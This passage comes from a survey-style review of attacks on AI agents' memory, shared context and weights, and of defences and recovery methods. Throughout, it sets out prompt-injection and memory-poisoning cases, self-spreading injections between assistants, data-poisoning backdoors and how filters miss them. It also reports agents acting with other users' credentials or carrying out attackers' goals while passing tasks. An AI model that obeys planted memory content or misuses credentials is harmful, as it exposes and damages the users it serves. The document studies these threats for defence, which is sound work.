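MemLeak is about leaked secrets, but if Bob's search can return Alice's entries, it can also return a malicious entry that an attacker planted through Alice's assistant. In the invented company, pooling memories this way would turn the 2,000 private memories into something like a second document index. A note in one employee's memory that matched 1% of all sessions would reach 400 sessions a month, while a properly private note could reach at most 20.

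*Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (2026) puts access checks in the software layer beneath the agents, so an agent cannot skip them. An agent can read a memory item only if it owns the item or the item is marked as shared. An item with a missing or malformed mark is treated as private. When every item was private, none of 450 tests exposed an item to the wrong agent. The checks do not cover whether an item is true, so a poisoned item marked as shared still reaches every agent.

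The rule also depends on correct ownership records, which are easy to lose. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes a bug in an agent memory system that extracted facts from conversations and saved them as separate entries. The extraction step did not record whose conversation each fact came from, and the system let every agent read entries that had no owner. As a result, every agent could read a remark Alice had made about a meeting. The developers found the bug before any outside user was exposed and fixed it with one line of code. This kind of failure violates "scope non-expansion", one of five properties that Ding and colleagues say stored state should preserve. Under this property, processing an item should never widen the group that may use it.

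Controlling what the search returns doesn't fully control what the agent says. In examples from *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark for agents that serve several people from one memory, some systems correctly refused a request for a protected medical chart or redacted their reply, but still revealed or confirmed the chart's type.

### From exposure to harm

Studies of disclosure often don't examine what happens after information is exposed. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) does so for a case with serious consequences, in which an agent working for Bob finds Alice's password in a shared memory. The study used AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users, and put 763 of these users' past logins in one store, with no attacker involved.

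They split the probability of harm into three rates:

Pr[S] = Pr[E] × Pr[B | E] × Pr[S | B]

Here, E means that another user's credential reaches the context, B means that the agent acts with it, and S means that the other user's account changes. Pr[E] corresponds to r, and the other two rates together make up h.

In the main setup, the search returned another user's credential for 84.7% of the apps that a task required. Across 54 ways of writing and searching the store, the rate ranged from 28.9% to 99.6%, and only partitioning the store by user removed this exposure. But the agents rarely used these credentials. A DeepSeek model acted with another user's login in none of 60 tasks when the notes read like accounts of earlier sessions, and in 3 of 60 when they were worded as facts about the current user. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in none of 30.

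Next, So and colleagues made the mistake easy by replacing the user's credential for one app in memory with another person's and presenting it as the user's record. Seven models acted with the wrong login in 80% to 94% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 used it in 31 of 35 runs and changed the other person's account in 15 of those, so with Pr[E] at 100%, the harm rate was 31/35 × 15/31, or 43%. This rate excludes runs in which the agent only read the other person's email, which is also a harm.

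When So and colleagues put the user's own credential back next to the wrong one, misuse fell from 31 of 35 runs to 1 for the DeepSeek model and to none for Sonnet. Naming each credential's owner in the note reduced misuse from 92 of 305 runs to 1 across all the paired comparisons. But much of the misuse came back when the note named the wrong owner, so a label protects users only if an attacker can't influence it.

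Checking only whether the task succeeded would have missed some of the harm. In 29 runs, the agent passed AppWorld's official test while using another person's login. In one of these runs, it bought the correct earbuds but used another person's saved card.

A report that a flaw "exposed" 2,000 users can therefore describe very different amounts of harm. At the rates for realistic retrieval, a shared store of passwords would expose nearly everyone and harm few, while a store with one missing entry and one misleading note could harm almost half of those it exposed. With other private information, the model does harm simply by repeating it to the wrong person. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) also measures the steps separately. It plants invented personal facts in an agent's working files, then records how often the agent opens the files and whether a fact ends up in another user's memory.

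### Changes that copy themselves

So far U has been a fixed number, set by the store's designer. It can grow if one agent passes the malicious change to the next.

Agents that work as a team often share working notes or message history. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of AutoGen, a framework for building such teams, whose group chat shows all participants the same history. One poisoned message therefore reaches every agent in the group, whereas with a lone agent it would affect only one context window.

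*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) tested whether an injection spreads between two simulated robot agents, Alice and Bob. In the default setup, a single call to the model decides what both robots do. An injection placed only in Alice's observations also contaminated Bob's behaviour in 100% of runs in one experiment and 60% in another, with five runs each. Giving each robot its own call stopped the spread, although the two still shared a task list and a combined memory. Five runs are too few to give a reliable rate, but the result suggests that the spread depends most on whether the agents share a context when they decide.

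Attacks can also spread between assistants with private memories, because people exchange documents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated groups of people who each have their own assistant, with a private memory and no way to contact the other assistants. One assistant reads a malicious document and retains its content in memory. When its user later asks for a new document, the assistant reproduces the content in it, and the next person's assistant picks it up. In the larger simulations, with assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna, the attack reached 60% to 80% of the assistants, through chains of up to eight hand-offs.

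Assistants paraphrase or drop parts of the malicious text at each hand-off, so the main version of the attack relies on an outside service that the attacker runs. This version fails if the assistants cannot send documents out. The researchers tuned the attack separately for each model. The users, documents and tasks were all synthetic, so the results show what can happen when people exchange many files but don't measure how often it happens.

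A simple model shows why the number of onward copies matters so much. If each compromised assistant compromises R others on average, the number affected after n hand-offs is

U = 1 + R + R² + … + Rⁿ

With R at 0.5, the total never reaches two assistants, however long the chain. After eight hand-offs, it is about 75 with R at 1.5 and 511 with R at 2. Real growth slows because assistants increasingly exchange documents with others that already carry the change. For the invented assistant, an R above one would mean that a note in one private memory is no longer limited to one user and 20 sessions a month. The note could also spread from one company to another, which a document in a company's index cannot do by itself.

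An attacker can also reach many private memories directly from one public source. Bu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Is it my preference?*, studied platforms where agents publish posts for other agents to read. They found that an agent that reads about another user's preference may save it as its own user's. Across five memory systems and six models, this steered the agent to a tool that the attacker controlled in 92.37% of cases on average, and got it to pass on private information in 69.57%. These rates apply only to agents that had read the post, and U depends on how many agents would read it on a real platform. Deleting the post does not remove the saved preferences, because each reader's memory has its own copy.

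In the largest simulated population in Lin and colleagues' survey, a jailbreak spread through up to one million agents that chatted in random pairs (Gu and colleagues, 2024). Random pairing favours the attacker because it gives every agent a route to every other. In *Topology Matters* (2026), Liu, Cao and colleagues measured how private information leaks through networks of agents. They recommend a more restricted network, with few links or a hierarchy, as much distance as possible between a potential attacker and a target, and limits on the hubs that connect many agents.

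## Which defences work on which kind of state?

Restricting who shares a store or a conversation limits how far a malicious change can spread, but the change still does damage inside the group. Other defences try to detect the change. A defender can check text that attacks an agent through its memory at four points: when it enters the context, when the agent writes it to the store, when it returns to the context in a later session, and when the model acts on it. *The Price of Safety* (2026) groups memory defences similarly, by whether they work when the agent writes, reads or acts. An attack on the weights arrives through training data or a model file, so it needs different checks.

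### Filters on what the model reads

An input filter flags probable attacks in incoming text before the model uses it. Its detection rate is the share of malicious inputs it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags.

Xie and colleagues tested four open filters on their stored prompt injections. They ran each filter in the session where the malicious text first arrived, and again in the later session where the system retrieved it from a store.

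| Filter | Caught on entry | Caught on return |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| Prompt Guard | 3.7% | 15.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| PIGuard | 14.8% | 36.2% |

The last column covers only attacks that were stored and later retrieved, so the two columns describe different sets of cases. PIGuard and the first Prompt Guard did better at retrieval. Saved notes may be easier to recognise as attacks than the original text, or the surviving cases may have been easier to begin with.

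Xie and colleagues attribute the low rates to the filters' design, which treats each interaction separately. That can't be the whole explanation, because on entry the filters had the malicious text as input, and the best of the four still missed 85% of it. Results from MPBench, Dash and colleagues' benchmark, suggest that much of the problem is in the text itself.

MPBench contains 3,240 poisoning attempts and 2,997 harmless examples. In each attempt, an agent does an ordinary task, such as reading an email, and the material includes malicious text. MPBench then checks the agent's memory and tests whether its response to a related question in a new session reflects the planted text. An attack is strong-signal if the raw text contains explicit wording, such as an order to remember something, and weak-signal if it looks like ordinary information, such as a company policy or a record of a successful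 task.

They ran four prompt-injection defences on these inputs, then retrained or adapted three of them for memory poisoning.

| Defence | All attacks caught | Strong-signal caught | Weak-signal caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.3% | 51.7% | 18.3% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 23.0% | 28.9% | 10.7% | 53.3% |
| CommandSans | 52.3% | 68.3% | 28.3% | 45.0% |
| PromptArmor | 67.7% | 84.4% | 42.5% | 1.0% |
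| PIGuard, retrained | 47.7% | 48.3% | 46.7% | 5.3% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.0% | 72.8% | 43.3% | 8.7% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.6% | 74.5% | 42.3% | 2.7% |

Dash and colleagues conclude that prompt-injection defences only partly cover memory poisoning. DataFilter failed outright, flagging harmless text more often than malicious text. PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter language model as its filter, caught most of the strong-signal attacks with few false alarms.

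Dash and colleagues also describe weak-signal text as indistinguishable from legitimate content at the input, but the retraining results don't quite support this. PIGuard's detection of weak-signal attacks rose from 18.3% to 46.7% after retraining, so some weak-signal text has features that a classifier can learn, unless the classifier learned quirks of the benchmark's wording. Still, no defence caught even half of the weak-signal attacks, with or without retraining.

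Even a low false-alarm rate is a burden when attacks are rare. Suppose a company runs PromptArmor on 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are malicious. At the measured rates, PromptArmor would flag about 68 of the malicious inputs and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 6% of its alarms would be real.

### Limits on what the model can do

A limit on tools restricts the agent whatever it has read, so unlike a filter it does not have to recognise an attack. Lin and colleagues describe several such systems. CaMeL, FIDES and PCAS separate the instructions that determine the agent's steps from the data it handles, which restricts how far text from a web page can influence the choice of tools. Progent sets detailed rules for individual tools. OpenAI's fix for SpAIware similarly closed the route for sending data out without removing the planted memory.

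Limits on tools can also contain an attack that an earlier check missed. Chu cites a flaw in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, that let malicious project files run code on a developer's machine. Signing software packages can keep a malicious file out, but once one gets in, only a sandbox (a closed-off environment for running code) limits the damage.

A rule about which tools may run does not catch an attack that changes what the tool acts on. In one of Li and colleagues' simulated cases, a user asks an agent to delete a discontinued product whose details the agent has saved. The agent calls the right tool but gives it a product number that the attacker supplied. Li and colleagues conclude that a defence must check both the requested action and the values that the agent takes from stored state. PerMIT, a system in Lin and colleagues' survey, does part of this by asking for confirmation of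 an exact value for a particular tool.

Involving the user doesn't always help, because an attack can use the agent's questions to collect the details it needs. In another of Li and colleagues' cases, a user asks about coffee shops, and the agent responds by requesting the ID of a private code repository and a collaborator's name. When the user supplies them, the agent gives the collaborator access to the repository and then answers the original question. Across such attacks, agents obtained every detail they needed in 50.9% of runs, but the simulated user was generally cooperative, and a real user might ask why the agent needed the information.

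Users also can't rely on failed tasks to detect an attack, because six of the seven models in the benchmark completed more than 60% of users' tasks while under attack. Gemini 3 Flash completed 65.2% and carried out the attacker's goal in 55.6% of cases.

### Checks before a write

*ConsistencyGate* (2026) scores a write gate with two numbers. One is the contamination rate, the share of stored entries that are false:

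ρ = false entries in the store / all entries in the store

A gate should be judged on admission recall, the share of correct candidates it lets through, as well as on the share of false entries it blocks, because it could block every false entry by rejecting everything. *MemPoison* (2026) includes such a gate, called RejectAll, to measure the harm done by rejecting every entry. It adjusts the thresholds of other defences so that they keep 85% of harmless entries and lose about one in seven.

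*ConsistencyGate* counts an entry as correct if it matches its source. If a web page gives the wrong closing day for the Millbrook library and the assistant copies it accurately, the entry still counts as correct. The measure therefore covers the assistant's note-taking mistakes but not falsehoods in the source.

According to *MemPoison*, a write-time defence has access only to the candidate entry, the channel it came through and the current contents of the memory. It can't take into account what the user will ask three weeks later, when a harmless-looking address may become the destination of a payment.

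Aegis, an open-source memory layer for agents, screens entries in four stages, any of which can flag an entry (*Utility Under Attack*, 2026). The first checks only structure, such as length and encoding. The last, which is optional, uses a language model to classify the text. To avoid delaying every write with an extra model call, it runs only when the source is untrusted or unknown, the entry is going to a shared store, or the previous stage flagged the entry but allowed it. Aegis also ranks entries by provenance (where they came from). *Utility Under Attack* tested both the screening and the ranking and found that one of them did not work in Aegis's shipped configuration.

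The gate in *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) rejects entries that contain credentials, quarantines some suspicious ones, rewrites others that resemble instructions, and admits the rest. It checks an entry again before moving it from one agent's private memory to a team's shared memory, with a somewhat stricter risk threshold (0.34, against 0.38 for a private write). The second check is useful because an entry that passed the first can affect more agents once it is shared.

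Li and colleagues compared three defences on 450 of their sleeper attacks per model: reliability instructions in the agent's prompt, a filter on tool results, and a runtime guard that checks both tool results and proposed writes to memory and skills. The table gives attack success rates.

| Defence | Overall | Qwen3.5-Plus | Qwen3.5-Flash | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8% | 36.9% | 14.7% | 42.4% | 33.3% |
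| Prompt instructions | 21.4% | 34.2% | 13.3% | 18.0% | 20.2% |
| Filter on tool results | 19.8% | 30.7% | 9.8% | 22.0% | 16.9% |
| Runtime guard | 16.4% | 22.2% | 11.3% | 16.9% | 15.1% |

The runtime guard cut the overall rate by about half, but not all of that reduction came from checking writes. The guard also checked tool results, and the filter on tool results alone brought the rate down to 19.8%. The two defences used different classifiers, so part of the remaining 3.4-point gap may come from a better classifier. In a third of the cases, the attack was planted in the conversation history, so there was no write to memory or skills to check.

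An agent's policy for writing to memory also has a large effect. Dash and colleagues ran MPBench on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, with the same underlying model. HERMES saves information more freely and loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent decides to search. OpenClaw saved text disguised as an ordinary fact in 8.3% of attempts, and HERMES did so in 64.5%. Multiplying the write and later-use rates for each type of attack, then averaging, gives an end-to-end rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. The agents differ in other ways, and the experiment used only one model, but the gap is much larger than any Li and colleagues found between defences.

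A cautious policy makes the agent remember less. Dash and colleagues point out that the free writing and retrieval such a policy restricts also helps agents with long tasks. Human approval has a similar drawback. VerificAgent, described in Lin and colleagues' survey, has people audit candidate memories and then freezes the approved set, so the agent stops learning between audits. When researchers told OpenClaw to wait for its owner's approval, most legitimate changes to its files stopped along with the malicious ones.

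The model itself sometimes acts as a gate. In Xie and colleagues' tests, 71.3% of the failed writes failed because the model explicitly refused.

### Labels and access rules for what comes back

If a malicious entry is already in the store, a defence can still affect whether the model reads it and how much influence it has. A provenance label records an entry's source and often its version and date. *MemPoison* tests a retrieval method that multiplies each entry's relevance score by a trust weight for its source, then passes the highest-scoring entries to the model. For example, a note from an unknown website with a relevance of 0.9 and a trust weight of 0.4 would score 0.36, and would rank below a company document with a relevance of 0.6 and a trust weight of 1, which would score 0.6.

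Provenance penalties also push down true information from unfamiliar sources. Lin and colleagues report a study by Karunanidhi (2026) in which plainly worded false statements got past content screening. Stronger penalties could restore accuracy, but they could also exclude legitimate evidence.

Labels also lose information when an agent processes an entry. Lin and colleagues describe work by Louck (2026) on how untrusted text can come to seem authoritative when an agent summarises it, a trusted tool repeats it, or several planted copies seem to confirm one another. Louck's remedy ties an entry's authority to its authenticated origin so that rewording can't raise it, but this depends on software that records the origin correctly. Even without an attacker, agents in another study in the survey sometimes stored a user's claim more confidently than the user had stated it.

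RobustRAG can limit the effect of corrupted passages without identifying them. It has the model answer from each retrieved passage separately and then combines the answers, which lets its designers guarantee a minimum quality as long as the number of corrupted passages stays under a limit. If five passages give the Millbrook library's opening days and one is false, the other four can outvote it. This doesn't help if only one passage mentions the library. Agent memory often has the same problem, because it usually holds just one copy of a fact such as a saved address.

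Access rules limit whose entries the search can return. Lin and colleagues state the requirement as

R(q, π, M) ⊆ {m ∈ M : π ∈ scope(m)}

where R is the search, q the query, π the person asking, M the memory and scope(m) the set of people allowed to use entry m. In words, a search may return only entries that the person asking is allowed to use. Partitioning a store by user is a simple way to satisfy the rule. It keeps a poisoned entry in Bob's memory away from Alice, but it does nothing about one in Alice's own memory, because Alice is allowed to read it.

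### Protecting files from the agent that owns them

Agents that run on a user's machine keep their memory and instructions in ordinary files, so the operating system can protect those files. Chen and colleagues tested how well this works when an attacker already controls the agent's decisions. They tried six ways of changing the main memory file of a simplified OpenClaw-style agent, with several different protections in place.

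Marking the file read-only blocked direct overwriting, appending and truncation. The agent could still delete or replace the file, because the folder's permissions control those actions, and it could switch the file back to writable. Giving ownership of the file to the administrator prevented the agent from making it writable again, but not from deleting or replacing it. Linux's immutable-file setting and the access-control systems AppArmor and Landlock each blocked all six changes. They also blocked an update that the operator had approved, because the agent makes approved and malicious updates with the same permissions.

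Detection has a similar problem. Chen and colleagues tested several detectors on 55 attacks and 60 harmless sessions, 32 of which included a legitimate change to the agent's own files. Some detectors could not judge every case.

| Detector | What it examines | Attacks flagged | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | File contents before and after | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | System events, against fixed rules | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
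| STIDE | Unfamiliar sequences of system calls | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| UNICORN | Links between processes and files | 35 of 41 | 35 of 47 |
| Statistical baseline for each type of work | Size and timing of writes | 20 of 23 | 7 of 60 |
| FIGS, a small learned model | Size, timing and related features of writes | 13 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

AIDE flagged all 32 harmless sessions with a legitimate change and none of the 28 without one, so it detects changes whether or not they are malicious. FIGS raised few false alarms, but it caught only 13 of the 55 attacks (24%) and could evaluate only 23.

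Chen and colleagues compared 21 malicious writes with 21 matched clean runs. In every case, operating-system records identified the changed file and traced the write to the agent. These records help an investigator, but they look the same for an honest update. Chen and colleagues suggest giving updates a separate path, such as a trusted program outside the agent that makes approved changes on its behalf. The system would then have a point at which to accept or reject an update, though the program would still need a way to tell good updates from bad.

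### Vetting data, signing files and testing weights

Defenders can guard against backdoors in the weights by vetting the training data, verifying the model file or testing the finished model's behaviour. None of the checks on stored text reveals such a backdoor.

Data vetting is a write gate for a training set. A vendor checks where documents come from and removes suspicious ones before training. This is difficult because about 250 malicious documents were enough to poison models of very different sizes. If a filter removed 90% of the malicious documents, the attacker could plant 2,500 and still have 250 left. That is ten times the work, but 2,500 documents is still a tiny part of a large web collection. A system that keeps learning from live input needs the same vetting for as long as it runs.

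Signing lets a developer detect changes to a finished weights file. The publisher computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the weights, and signs it with a private key. A developer who downloads the file recomputes the hash and checks it against the signature. Chu recommends a similar check on an agent's other components, using a manifest that the system verifies before it starts. A valid signature shows that the file is the one the publisher signed, but the file may still contain a backdoor that entered through the training data or that the publisher planted.

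Behavioural tests, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour), can find a flaw without anyone knowing its origin, but only if a test sets it off. If a trigger appears in a test with probability q, the chance that at least one of N independent tests includes it is 1 − (1 − q)^N. For a trigger that appears in one session in a million, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of including it, and reaching a 95% chance takes about three million. Chu points out that the set of possible triggers has no limit, so nobody can test them all. Testers who know what an attacker might want can improve these odds, for example by including the names of likely target companies.

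Tests of ordinary ability sometimes expose a backdoor indirectly. For example, the largest coding model that Zhan and colleagues backdoored lost most of its programming ability. The literature also contains few defences for this kind of state. None of the 116 papers in Chu's survey offers a defence against dormant payloads in the packages and model files that developers install.

### Can a defence in one layer detect an attack in another?

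Chu argues that the mismatch between defences and attacks is a matter of logic. The survey's "non-transferability" proposition states that a defence at one layer of an agent has no power to detect an attack at another. Let Zᵢ be everything that a defence at layer i can read, and let j be a different layer. The argument has three steps:

1. The defence's decision to raise an alarm depends only on Zᵢ.
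2. An attack confined to layer j leaves the probability distribution of Zᵢ unchanged.
3. Therefore Pr[alarm | attack] = Pr[alarm | no attack].

The defence flags the attack exactly as often as it flags harmless activity. One of Chu's examples is a filter that reads tokens and so cannot observe the lists of numbers a memory store uses to index its entries.

The whole argument depends on the second step. In the main text, Chu derives this step from the assumption that the layers are disjoint, meaning that no item of data belongs to two of them. But separate layers can still affect each other. For example, when a search returns a changed memory entry, the changed text enters the context. The version in Chu's appendix instead assumes that the attack leaves every other layer unchanged. This makes the theorem valid, but its conclusion is then little more than a restatement of the assumption.

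A poisoned memory can do harm through the model's answers only by entering the context, where a filter can read it.

Xie and colleagues' measurements on returning text allow a rough test of whether the proposition applies to stored injections. If it did, a filter on the context would flag them no more often than harmless text. PIGuard flagged 36.2% of them, and it flagged 0.3% of harmless inputs in MPBench. The benchmarks differ, but the gap is too large to be explained by the choice of examples. Two of the other filters flagged only 0.4% on return, which is consistent with the proposition. However, they did almost as badly on entry, when the text was in the layer they were reading, so it is more likely that they are weak detectors.

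Input filters can't detect some attacks. A malicious script in a skill can run without the model reading it, so a filter on the context never sees it. A backdoor in the weights can have a naturally occurring trigger, such as a company's name in a file path, which leaves the input identical to what a clean model would receive. A limit on tools can still stop that backdoor, because it eventually makes the model request an action. For example, a rule against sending credentials to unknown addresses applies whether the request came from a web page, a saved note or the weights.

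Chu acknowledges that the theorem doesn't cover defences that read more than one layer or attacks that span several. Chu also writes that dangerous attacks are frequently of this kind. The survey's advice to put a control at every layer, because attackers will choose an unguarded one, doesn't depend on the theorem. But few designers could follow it from published work alone, because seven of the 28 cells in Chu's grid of seven layers and four delays have no published defence. Researchers have documented attacks in three of those seven. Coverage in real products may be better, since the survey includes only 18 papers on defences and leaves out most of the unpublished defences that companies use.

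## What does it take to undo a change?

Defences miss some malicious changes, and someone then has to remove them from a system already in use. The difficulty depends on which state changed and what the system has since produced from it.

### Ending a session

Ending the session removes a malicious change to the context, but anything the agent wrote elsewhere during the session stays. By then the agent may have saved a note, edited a skill file, passed a message to another agent or sent an email.

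Ding and colleagues distinguish three kinds of rollback, or returning to an earlier good state. One reverts stored facts, another compensates for a half-finished task, and the third undoes an effect outside the system, such as a payment. Only 27 of the 435 works in their survey offer any kind of rollback, and rollback of outside effects is the rarest. None of the 435 reports how often recovery succeeds or what resources it takes.

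### Deleted entries that still come back

Many memory systems handle deletion by making an entry harder to find instead of removing it. The survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) separates forgetting, which lowers the chance that a search returns an entry, from deletion, which changes what the system stores. Ding and colleagues point out that a system that gives old entries less weight can still return one if the query is right. Other systems use soft revocation, marking an outdated entry as invalid but keeping it for auditors.

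Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether that mark stops an agent from acting on the entry. They gave five memory systems an old company policy and its replacement, then asked an agent an ordinary question that required choosing between a safe and an unsafe action. In one of the nine scenarios, the old policy let a single reviewer approve a software release. They ran each scenario ten times with each of nine models.

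None of the five systems enforced revocation in every case. A system could fail by not marking the old policy as revoked, by hiding the mark from the application, or by showing the mark but still returning the old policy. For example, mem0 withheld entries with an expiry mark by default, but it didn't mark the old policy when the new one arrived as ordinary text. Two systems returned both policies and ranked the old one higher in every scenario, and agents took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. The agents couldn't tell which policy was current because applications usually pass on an entry's text without its status.

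An operator who marks a poisoned entry as invalid depends on the same mechanism, although this experiment had no attacker. Shen and colleagues built a guard that checks entries as the agent reads them, but it can withhold a revoked entry only if the mark is visible or the entry contradicts its replacement.

### Originals and offspring

Even a real deletion removes only one entry, and the system may have made others from it. *MemoryDojo* measures how often this matters. The benchmark has 155 task sequences, with a new session for each task, and supports five memory systems. In the main tests, a malicious instruction appears once, in a tool result during the first session, and the attacker does nothing more.

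The researchers compare the memory before and after that first session. The originals are the entries that the session created or changed and that contain the malicious text. The offspring are entries that pick up the text later, for example when the agent follows the instruction and the system saves a record of what it did. For each later session in which the memory returns malicious text, let o be 1 if the returned entries include an original, and let d be 1 if they include an offspring. Otherwise each is 0. The session counts as:

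- original only, if o(1 − d) = 1;
- offspring only, if (1 − o)d = 1;
- both, if od = 1.

The table gives the shares for GPT-5.6 Luna on sequences of 3 to 35 related tasks. "Any offspring" is the sum of the two columns before it. The last column gives the same sum for malicious text that the researchers optimised for each memory system.

| Memory system | Original only | Offspring only | Both | Any offspring | Any offspring, optimised text |
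|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 60.3% | 8.0% | 31.7% | 39.7% | 62.8% |
| Graphiti | 81.9% | 5.5% | 12.7% | 18.2% | 37.3% |
| Letta | 77.3% | 1.7% | 21.0% | 22.7% | 53.5% |
| Mem0 | 78.1% | 0.9% | 21.0% | 21.9% | 46.1% |
| Memora | 62.4% | 6.6% | 31.1% | 37.7% | 52.3% |

If an operator had deleted only the originals just before each of these sessions, malicious text would still have been retrieved in 18% to 40% of them, or in 37% to 63% with the optimised text. The true figures might be higher, because a search that no longer finds the original may return an entry derived from it instead. The figures also depend on how a system saves its sessions. MemoryDojo leaves retrieved memories out of the record it saves, whereas a product that saved the whole context could copy old entries into new ones every time it saved a session.

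An operator who searches the store for the exact malicious wording will miss reworded versions and fragments, which the benchmark also counts. In one run with Memora, a search returned a harmless fact linked to the poisoned record of an earlier session. Memora then followed the link and added the poisoned record to the context, although the search hadn't returned it.

Waiting for the text to fade is unreliable too. With ordinary wording, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in at least one later session in 14.5% of runs with Mem0 and 45.7% with A-MEM. In longer sequences of up to 60 sessions, the effect weakened as more sessions passed for four of the systems. With Letta, the attack kept succeeding in about 15% of tasks, probably because Letta loads a block of core memory into every session. The result also depended on what was already in memory. When the researchers first filled it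 with about 50 harmless conversations, the attack never succeeded in a later Letta session.

### Summaries that look clean

Some text derived from harmful content contains nothing a filter would flag. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) simulated online discussions in which each agent saw a running summary and the message it was answering. They ran each discussion twice, changing only whether the first agent was hostile or constructive. A classifier scored each text for toxicity from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold.

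They ran 200 pairs on GPT-4o mini. Every summary scored below the threshold, and the average after a hostile start was only 0.085. But the messages that later agents wrote averaged 0.141 after a hostile start and 0.001 after a constructive one. The difference is the "sub-threshold propagation gap":

SPG = E[tox(v) | tox(M) < 0.5, hostile] − E[tox(v) | tox(M) < 0.5, constructive]

Here M is the summary, v is the next message and tox is the classifier's score. A summary might include only the fact that the discussion has become heated. That is inoffensive, but the next agent still learns from it what tone to expect.

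Rewriting the finished summaries reduced the gap from 0.140 to 0.086, while redacting toxic messages before the system summarised them reduced it to 0.0004. Timing may not explain all of this difference, because early redaction also cleaned the message that the next agent was answering. Still, the gap was 0.097 when agents saw only the summary, so the summaries carried some of the hostility. The effect varies by model, and with Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller open model, the gap was only 0.015 before any cleaning.

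The experiment measured tone, but the same thing could easily happen to false facts or hidden instructions. Suppose an assistant turns the false note about the Millbrook library into "prefers library visits from Tuesday onwards". A search for "closed on Mondays" wouldn't find this preference, and nothing in it looks wrong. Rebuilding the summary from cleaned sources is safer than editing it.

### Tracing what came from a bad entry

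To find offspring reliably, a system has to record what it used to make each entry. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, represent a memory as a graph in which an arrow from u to v means that the system used u to produce v. If F is the set of bad entries, the entries that need attention are

C(F) = Reach(F; E)

where E is the set of arrows and Reach gives F itself plus everything that can be reached from F by following them. The repair then has four steps:

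1. Withdraw all of C(F) from service.
2. Build replacements from sources that are still valid.
3. Test the replacements.
4. Return to service only those that pass and whose own sources have also been repaired.

Zhao and colleagues tested MemoRepair on two benchmarks after an entry had been deleted, corrected or made obsolete by a change to a tool. Six existing memory systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected entries in service. MemoRepair left none, which follows from its first step, so the amount it could restore is more informative. After deletions, it restored 22.4% of the repair candidates on one benchmark and 5.1% on the other. Attempting every possible repair raised these figures only to 24.6% and 5.5%. Most of the derived material can't be rebuilt without the deleted source, so a thorough clean-up also loses useful entries.

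These results assume complete records. When Zhao and colleagues removed 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5% of the arrows at random, the share of affected entries left in service rose to 8.6%, 17.7%, 34.2% and 61.8%. These shares are close to what we would expect if reaching each entry required about 19 intact arrows. If each arrow is missing with probability p, the chance of failing to reach an entry is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁹, which gives 9%, 17%, 32% and 62%. So a system that derives entries from other derived entries needs nearly perfect records.

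*Stashbird* (2026) handles entries that have several sources by recording which conversations support each item. When a user deletes a conversation, it removes that conversation from the records and keeps any item that has other support. It also withholds affected summaries from search until it has regenerated them. Keeping items with other support preserves more useful information, but a claim that an attacker planted in two conversations would remain after the user deleted one of them.

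Records of origin help even when nobody knows which entries are bad. *memorywire* (2026) compared seven ways of recovering a poisoned store. Removing everything from untrusted sources worked best, with a recovery score of 0.64. Detectors that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036, about the same as doing nothing. But no automatic procedure could handle a malicious instruction inside an otherwise legitimate record from a trusted source, because deleting the record also destroyed the true information in it. A person has to review such entries. *MemAudit* (2026) estimates how much each stored memory contributed to the bad behaviour, looks for entries with unusual connections, and ranks the suspicious ones for removal.

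However, Ding and colleagues note that a ledger that never erases anything is good for audits but makes it impossible to fulfil deletion requests.

### Restoring an earlier copy

An operator can avoid most of the tracing by restoring a snapshot of the store from before the attack. The snapshot must predate the first bad write, which may have happened long before the first sign of trouble if the change was dormant. Restoring it also removes everything the system has learned since the snapshot, unless the operator can separate that from the attacker's changes.

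Restoring an agent in the middle of a task can also cause new harm. *ACRFence* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes the payment, then contacts a confirmation service that Bob controls, and the service's response crashes the agent. If the software restores the agent to a point before the payment, the agent may pay Bob again. The researchers surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that guarantees a tool call will run exactly once.

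An ordinary program can safely retry a request to a bank by sending it again unchanged, because the bank recognises the duplicate. An agent may word the request slightly differently the second time, so the bank treats it as new. Ding and colleagues warn that a restored agent can also regain revoked or used-up permissions. They recommend recording irreversible actions and replaying the recorded result instead of resending the request.

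### Repairing the weights

A vendor that finds a backdoor can restore a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training, from before the model saw the malicious data. It can also retrain without that data, or use unlearning, which suppresses what a model learned from particular data without retraining it from the start. If the malicious documents were in the pre-training data, the latest clean checkpoint may be so early that restoring it means repeating most of the training.

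Xu and colleagues recommend planning for reversal in systems that train on agents' accumulated notes. They suggest versioning checkpoints and keeping new learning in adapters that serve a limited group and that an operator can switch off.

Zhao and colleagues compared retraining with seven unlearning methods that need less computation, testing them on an adapter for a model with 7 billion parameters. The table shows retraining and two of the other methods, with computation given relative to the method that needs the least.

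| Method | Unwanted data suppressed | Useful ability kept | Results that passed all checks | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 91.8% | 96.2% | 92.5% | 8.4 |
| BLUR | 88.2% | 91.9% | 82.1% | 3.7 |
| LUNE | 86.4% | 93.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |

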